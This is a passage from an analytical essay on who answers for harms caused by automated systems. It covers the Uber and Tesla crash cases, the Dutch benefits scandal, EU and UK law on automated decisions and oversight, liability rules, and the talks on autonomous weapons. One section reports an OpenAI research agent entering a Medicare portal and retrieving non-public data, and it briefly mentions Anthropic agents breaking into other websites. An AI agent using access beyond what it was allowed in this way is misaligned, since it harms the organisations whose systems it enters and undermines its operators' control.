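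Prosecutors decided in the same month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality, and €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines expressed condemnation, but one part of the state was paying another, so they had no net cost to the state. The government also promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Thompson's worry that the burden of punishing an organisation falls on its members applies here in an odd way, since the taxpayers who funded this compensation included the victims.

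### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software failed to identify her correctly or predict her path, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking at her phone.

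The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly, and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent. Uber had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The board listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as further factors. The board lists such factors to help prevent other crashes, so being listed does not show that someone deserves blame.

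Uber's engineers were in the best position to understand the software's limits. Days before the crash, an employee called Robbie Miller had also warned executives about the wider programme, writing that the test cars were having too many accidents and that their drivers needed better training and supervision. Vasquez did not need to understand the software to know that it might fail, because her job existed to guard against that possibility.

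Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The term "moral crumple zone", which many people apply to Vasquez, only partly fits her. It means an operator who is blamed for a failure they could hardly control, but Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she does seem to have been at fault. It is harder to justify prosecuting only her, when Uber had made her lapse more likely and more dangerous.

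### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury divided the fault for another death between a driver and a manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it, and the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

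McGee said he had expected the car to brake for obstacles. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

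| | Share of fault | Share of the compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation plus the punitive damages, about $243 million in total. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The percentages measure how the jury compared the two parties' faults to divide compensation, not how much each party contributed causally. If McGee had kept his eyes on the road, or if the car had stopped for the parked vehicle, Benavides would probably have lived. Each failure would then have a formal degree of responsibility of 1, because the death depended on each of them.

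The percentages add up to 100 because the jury had to divide a fixed total among the parties it was asked to compare. They do not show how Tesla's share should be divided among the engineers, the managers and whoever wrote its advertising. Jurors also do not publish reasons for their figures, so outsiders cannot tell what would have made Tesla's share 40% instead.

A party's share of the fault does not limit the punitive damages it must pay. Tesla had a third of the fault but owed almost three quarters of the $329 million in total damages. This makes sense if compensation depends on comparing the parties' fault, while punitive damages depend on how badly one of them behaved. A headline that reports only the 33% makes the verdict sound much milder than it was.

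### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed personal health records. The model was unreleased and ran without the usual safeguards of public products.

Fewer parties were involved in this case than in the others. OpenAI had built the model, ran it and controlled its safeguards, so control and knowledge were not spread along a supply chain. The information still took a long time to reach the people who needed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026.

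| Period, in Australian time | Length | Who did not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI's security team had not documented the incident |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had documented it but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

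OpenAI is responsible for most, but not all, of this delay. It sent its message to an address for public tip-offs, and Services Australia did not look at the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff then spent several days checking the problem. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute also did not find out for nine days.

OpenAI apologised publicly in late September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said that the company's response "was not good enough". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately in future, and he supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids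 full public glare*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear.

Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it was better to inform people even with partial information, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. This is also a good argument for a duty to answer before fault is proven. Kwon accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself, so it could not have asked for an explanation until OpenAI came forward.

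He was more guarded about responsibility for the breach itself. He called it accidental and "not super-sophisticated", and suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since other people may use agents to attack websites on purpose. But a weakness in the website does not excuse OpenAI for running an agent that could exploit it. An accidental breach can still be someone's fault, depending on earlier decisions such as running the agent without the usual safeguards.

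Kwon's testimony shows that a company can answer as a group agent, through a representative who need not have been at fault himself. Thompson would still want to know who approved the safeguards for this run and who decided to wait in August. Altman would have drawn more attention, as The Straits Times notes, but someone much less famous might be best able to answer those questions.

The inquiry also heard from Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' websites. Its head of safeguards said the company had found no cases involving Australian government sites. In October the government was still considering whether OpenAI's agent had broken Australian law. By December, according to Information Age, the incident had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

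### Patterns and exceptions

In several of these cases, people were officially held responsible for a wrong much narrower than the harm. The corruption findings hold Withnell and Wilson responsible for misleading other officials, but not for almost 400,000 people's losses. Vasquez admitted to endangering Herzberg, not to killing her. This roughly follows Thompson's recommendation that investigators describe failures more narrowly, and it did identify particular people, but it can leave victims dissatisfied. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account under Robodebt, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising" in Canberra Daily. The main exception is the Benavides case, where the jury had to assign fault for the death and injury themselves.

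Blame does not always fall on whoever is closest to the machine. It did in the Tempe criminal case, but the official findings about Robodebt were largely against senior officials. In the Benavides verdict, the jury put most of the fault on the driver, but Tesla had to pay more than any other party. Who is held responsible may depend on which institution is judging. A criminal court needs an individual whose guilt prosecutors can prove, which is easier when a video shows a distracted driver, whereas a civil court can order a company to pay. Five well-known cases are too few to establish this, and they became well known partly because somebody investigated them.

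Organisations often had a warning before the harm became public. Social Services had its legal advice, the Dutch tax authority had Palmen's memo, and Uber had Miller's email. In each case the people with the power to act did not act on it or did so too late. An overseer with the authority to suspend the system might have helped if such warnings had reached her. She would have been less useful in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's security team found the breach only by reviewing billions of its agents' past runs.

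## What do laws and states require of human control?

The courts and commissions in these cases mostly applied general rules on negligence, corruption or privacy after the harm had happened. Some newer laws apply before harm happens. They require a person to take part in certain decisions, or require firms to build and staff their systems so that someone can oversee them. Other laws determine who has to pay when these safeguards fail. States have agreed on much less for weapons, and in November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument that may or may not be binding.

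### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human being, give their side and contest the decision.

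Stopping a tenant's housing benefit has legal effects, but the agency can argue that the decision was not "solely" automated because a caseworker confirms every stop. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, a reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The caseworker could have refused, but she never opened the file, so on this reading the tenant faced a solely automated decision. The agency would then need one of the exceptions, most likely a law on benefits with suitable safeguards.

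The guidelines give agencies a reason to carry out real reviews. But the tenant can rely on the guidelines only if she finds out how the caseworker works, and she is unlikely to learn that from a letter announcing the stop.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret for commercial reasons. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

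The EU Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

The court ruled this way mainly to prevent a gap in protection. Otherwise, the credit agency would have owed the woman no explanation under these rules because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. The housing agency has the same split between the people who know about a defect and the people who expect to answer for it. In the credit case, the court placed the duty to answer on the credit agency, which knew how the score worked.

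The court did not specify, however, how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. If lenders almost always follow the score, that is good evidence that they rely on it, but frequent disagreement proves little, because they may be overriding it at random. The ruling also may not cover everyone who contributed to a decision at an earlier stage. The GDPR places these duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A developer that sells fraud-scoring software for an agency to run on the agency's own computers usually does not decide this, so the tenant would still have to turn to the agency.

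In February 2025, the court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that she was entitled to have the agency explain the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or a court has to weigh the firm's interest against the customer's.

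An explanation of this kind gives one person a small part of the information needed to judge whether a system meets the tracking condition. If the agency told the tenant that it would not have flagged her if she had earned a steady salary, she would know that irregular work had counted as a sign of fraud in her score.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. These provisions came into force in February 2026.

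The UK test is close to the one in the European guidelines, but its consequences are different. EU law forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most such decisions if the organisation informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

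An agency could therefore drop the caseworker and review only the decisions that people contest. This might be an improvement, because if 150 of the 575 flagged tenants objected, checking their files properly would take 62.5 hours, compared with almost 240 for all 575, and each objector would get a real review. But the other 425 would get no review, and they would probably include people who were ill, did not understand the letter or were afraid of the agency. The Act also does not generally require the agency to do the review before it stops the payment.

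British courts can take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU. The duty to consider profiling supports a similar result, since it is hard to argue that a person who merely passes on a score is meaningfully involved. It is less clear whether the firm that calculated the score could be held responsible for the decision under the British test.

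### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The requirements of data protection law depend mostly on what kind of decision somebody made. The EU AI Act of 2024 also regulates the system, and divides oversight between the developer (the "provider") and the deployer. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the housing agency's score would very probably qualify.

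Article 14 covers the design of human oversight, and Article 26 covers its use. Article 12 requires built-in logging.

| | What the developer must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Knowledge | Enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Follow the instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough |
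| Power to act | Enable them to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system | Monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer if it may pose a serious risk |
| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Together, these duties nearly require two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, causal power and epistemic access. They might also expose several faults in the housing example. The developer would have to disclose what it knows about the score's limits, and the director could not assign the reviews to someone without the necessary training.

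Neither article mentions how much time a reviewer needs. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, in which case the four-minute limit would breach Article 26. But an agency could try to meet this requirement with a training course. The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because it requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the problem. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning people about a biased AI did not help.

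When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A second reviewer helps most when looking at different evidence, because two people who see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score may well make the same mistake.

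The Act also covers firms further back in the chain. The developer of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers of components and services, setting out the information and technical access it needs from them. A firm that substantially modifies such a system takes on the developer's duties. The integrator that dropped the missing-data warning might count as having done this, though it could argue that it had only tidied the display. These rules mostly govern dealings between neighbouring firms, so a data supplier would not learn from them alone what happens several contracts later.

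The oversight duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The European Commission had reasonably argued for a delay because the technical standards firms need in order to comply were not ready. Until the duties apply, a tenant in the EU depends mainly on the GDPR and ordinary administrative law.

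### Joint and several liability

None of these duties covers the tenant's rent. If several parties are legally responsible for the same loss, the law can make each pay only its own share, or it can make them *jointly and severally* liable, which means she can claim the whole sum from any one of them. That party can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose she loses £12,000, and a court finds the agency 50% responsible, the developer 30% and the data supplier 20%. The developer is bankrupt. The last column assumes that she claims everything from the agency, which then recovers the supplier's share.

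| | Share | Paid if each owes only its share | Paid under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 50% | £6,000 | £9,600 |
| Developer | 30% | £0 | £0 |
| Data supplier | 20% | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| **Tenant receives** | | **£8,400** | **£12,000** |

Under the first rule, the tenant, who did nothing wrong, bears the bankrupt developer's £3,600, and under the second, the agency does. Some legal systems would divide this sum between the agency and the supplier. In proportion to their shares, the agency would bear about £2,571 and the supplier about £1,029.

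Joint liability can be hard on a minor contributor. If the agency could not pay either, the supplier would owe the full £12,000 despite bearing only a fifth of the responsibility. This would be indefensible as a measure of blame, but it is easier to defend as a way of deciding who bears the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so Tesla owed only a third of the compensation in the Benavides case.

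Joint liability also lets the victim collect money before each party's share is settled. She still has to show that the party she sues is liable at all, and for software this can be the hardest step.

### Software as a product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

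Several firms may be liable for one defect. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in or authorised. A component can be a digital service, such as the live traffic data that a navigation system needs. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer can agree in advance with a small software company not to reclaim compensation from it, but such a contract does not limit the victim's claim.

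The directive also helps victims who lack evidence. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

When a court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the effect of the product's ability to learn after release. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates cannot avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect later. But a manufacturer normally has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. This defence leaves a narrow version of Matthias's gap. The manufacturer must show that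 nobody could have discovered the defect, which is much harder than showing that it did not predict a particular mistake. Countries can remove the defence under certain conditions.

But the directive would probably not help the housing tenant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. A stopped payment is a purely financial loss, so she could claim only if it had also caused one of these harms, for instance by making her ill. The executive who missed his meeting because of Matthias's lifts would get no compensation either.

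The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who claim under national rules that do require fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

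The GDPR may be more useful to the tenant than either directive. Under Article 82, people can claim compensation for financial and other losses from a breach of the regulation, and using outdated income records may be such a breach. If several organisations took part in the same unlawful processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. An organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. But the tenant still has to prove that there was a breach and that it caused her loss, and a fraud score can wrongly flag someone even when no one has broken data protection law.

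### "Human judgment" in American weapons policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US weapons policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings. They have also said that exercising this judgment does not require a person to steer the weapon by hand.

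The directive also requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operators. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials have to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

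The American position is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which also allows people to exercise control from a distance and through a weapon's design. The reviews even identify particular officials who could answer for approving a weapon. The important difference is that a weapon can lack *meaningful* control even if its owner is satisfied with it, whereas the directive leaves the department to judge what is appropriate for its own weapons. The directive is also only an internal policy, which a later administration can rewrite.

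### The text adopted in Geneva in September 2026

From 2024, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible international instrument under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

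The report first defines a lethal autonomous weapon, roughly, as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system *is capable of*, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, such as tanks, meets the definition. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation that the attack's planners have identified themselves.

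The group spent much of its final week debating the word order in its paragraph on control. An earlier version required "human judgment and control", and the chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgment". In the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel feared that the older phrase would suggest continuous human control while a weapon operates. The UK argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs, and that states must preserve human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. The chair's version prevailed. Greece had preferred the older phrase but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

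States disagreed about when people must be able to intervene in a weapon's operation. Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout that operation. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to a missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, agreed that those laws do not always require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, they require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them.

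The ICRC's version seems the most useful, because it allows fast defensive weapons without treating the press of a button as enough human control. A commander could meet it by confining a weapon to a small area for a few minutes after checking that no civilians were there, but not by releasing it over a city for a week, even with an off switch.

The final text is weaker than the drafts in several respects. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had said that requiring systems to be predictable and reliable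 was essential to making human control meaningful.

A smaller change raises a problem similar to one with the tracing condition. The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and said, according to a United Nations transcript, that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that a system's use and effects *can* be understood. Under this wording, an officer could comply without reading the test report.

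The ICRC had also asked for the July draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the danger of allowing other targets, it gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow temporarily. An autonomous weapon told to attack the bus might strike after the soldiers had returned it. In November, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

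States also disagree about what they accepted. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and do not require constant direct human control. At a meeting the following week, France said that the report provided clear prohibitions and the structure of a future instrument, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But France thought that experts still had to work out how to implement accountability and how far a weapon may change the parameters of its own mission.

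### Two more years of talks

The Convention's member states met from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, an addition to the Convention that would bind the states that join it.

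The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

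Most states support a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 states in favour during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for states to negotiate an instrument. Supporters argue that weapons are developing faster than diplomacy, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama added that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if the use of a weapon results in a war crime.

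The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. Russia argued in September that existing law applies in full to these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India did not want new rules to stigmatise emerging technologies, and pointed out that states face different security threats. It preferred more discussion to a quick treaty.

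Both sides accept that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those laws are specific enough. The opponents' position is somewhat awkward because the United States itself told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified systems. If this is still unclear after more than ten years of talks, existing law alone gives a commander limited guidance. The United States would reply that states can clarify their obligations, and compare how they meet them, without creating new ones.

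The Convention works by consensus, so any member can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, as an alternative. South Africa also wants a treaty but warns against leaving the Convention, because it brings together states with different military interests. Supporters of a landmine ban faced this choice in the 1990s and negotiated their treaty outside the Convention. Most of the world joined it, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.
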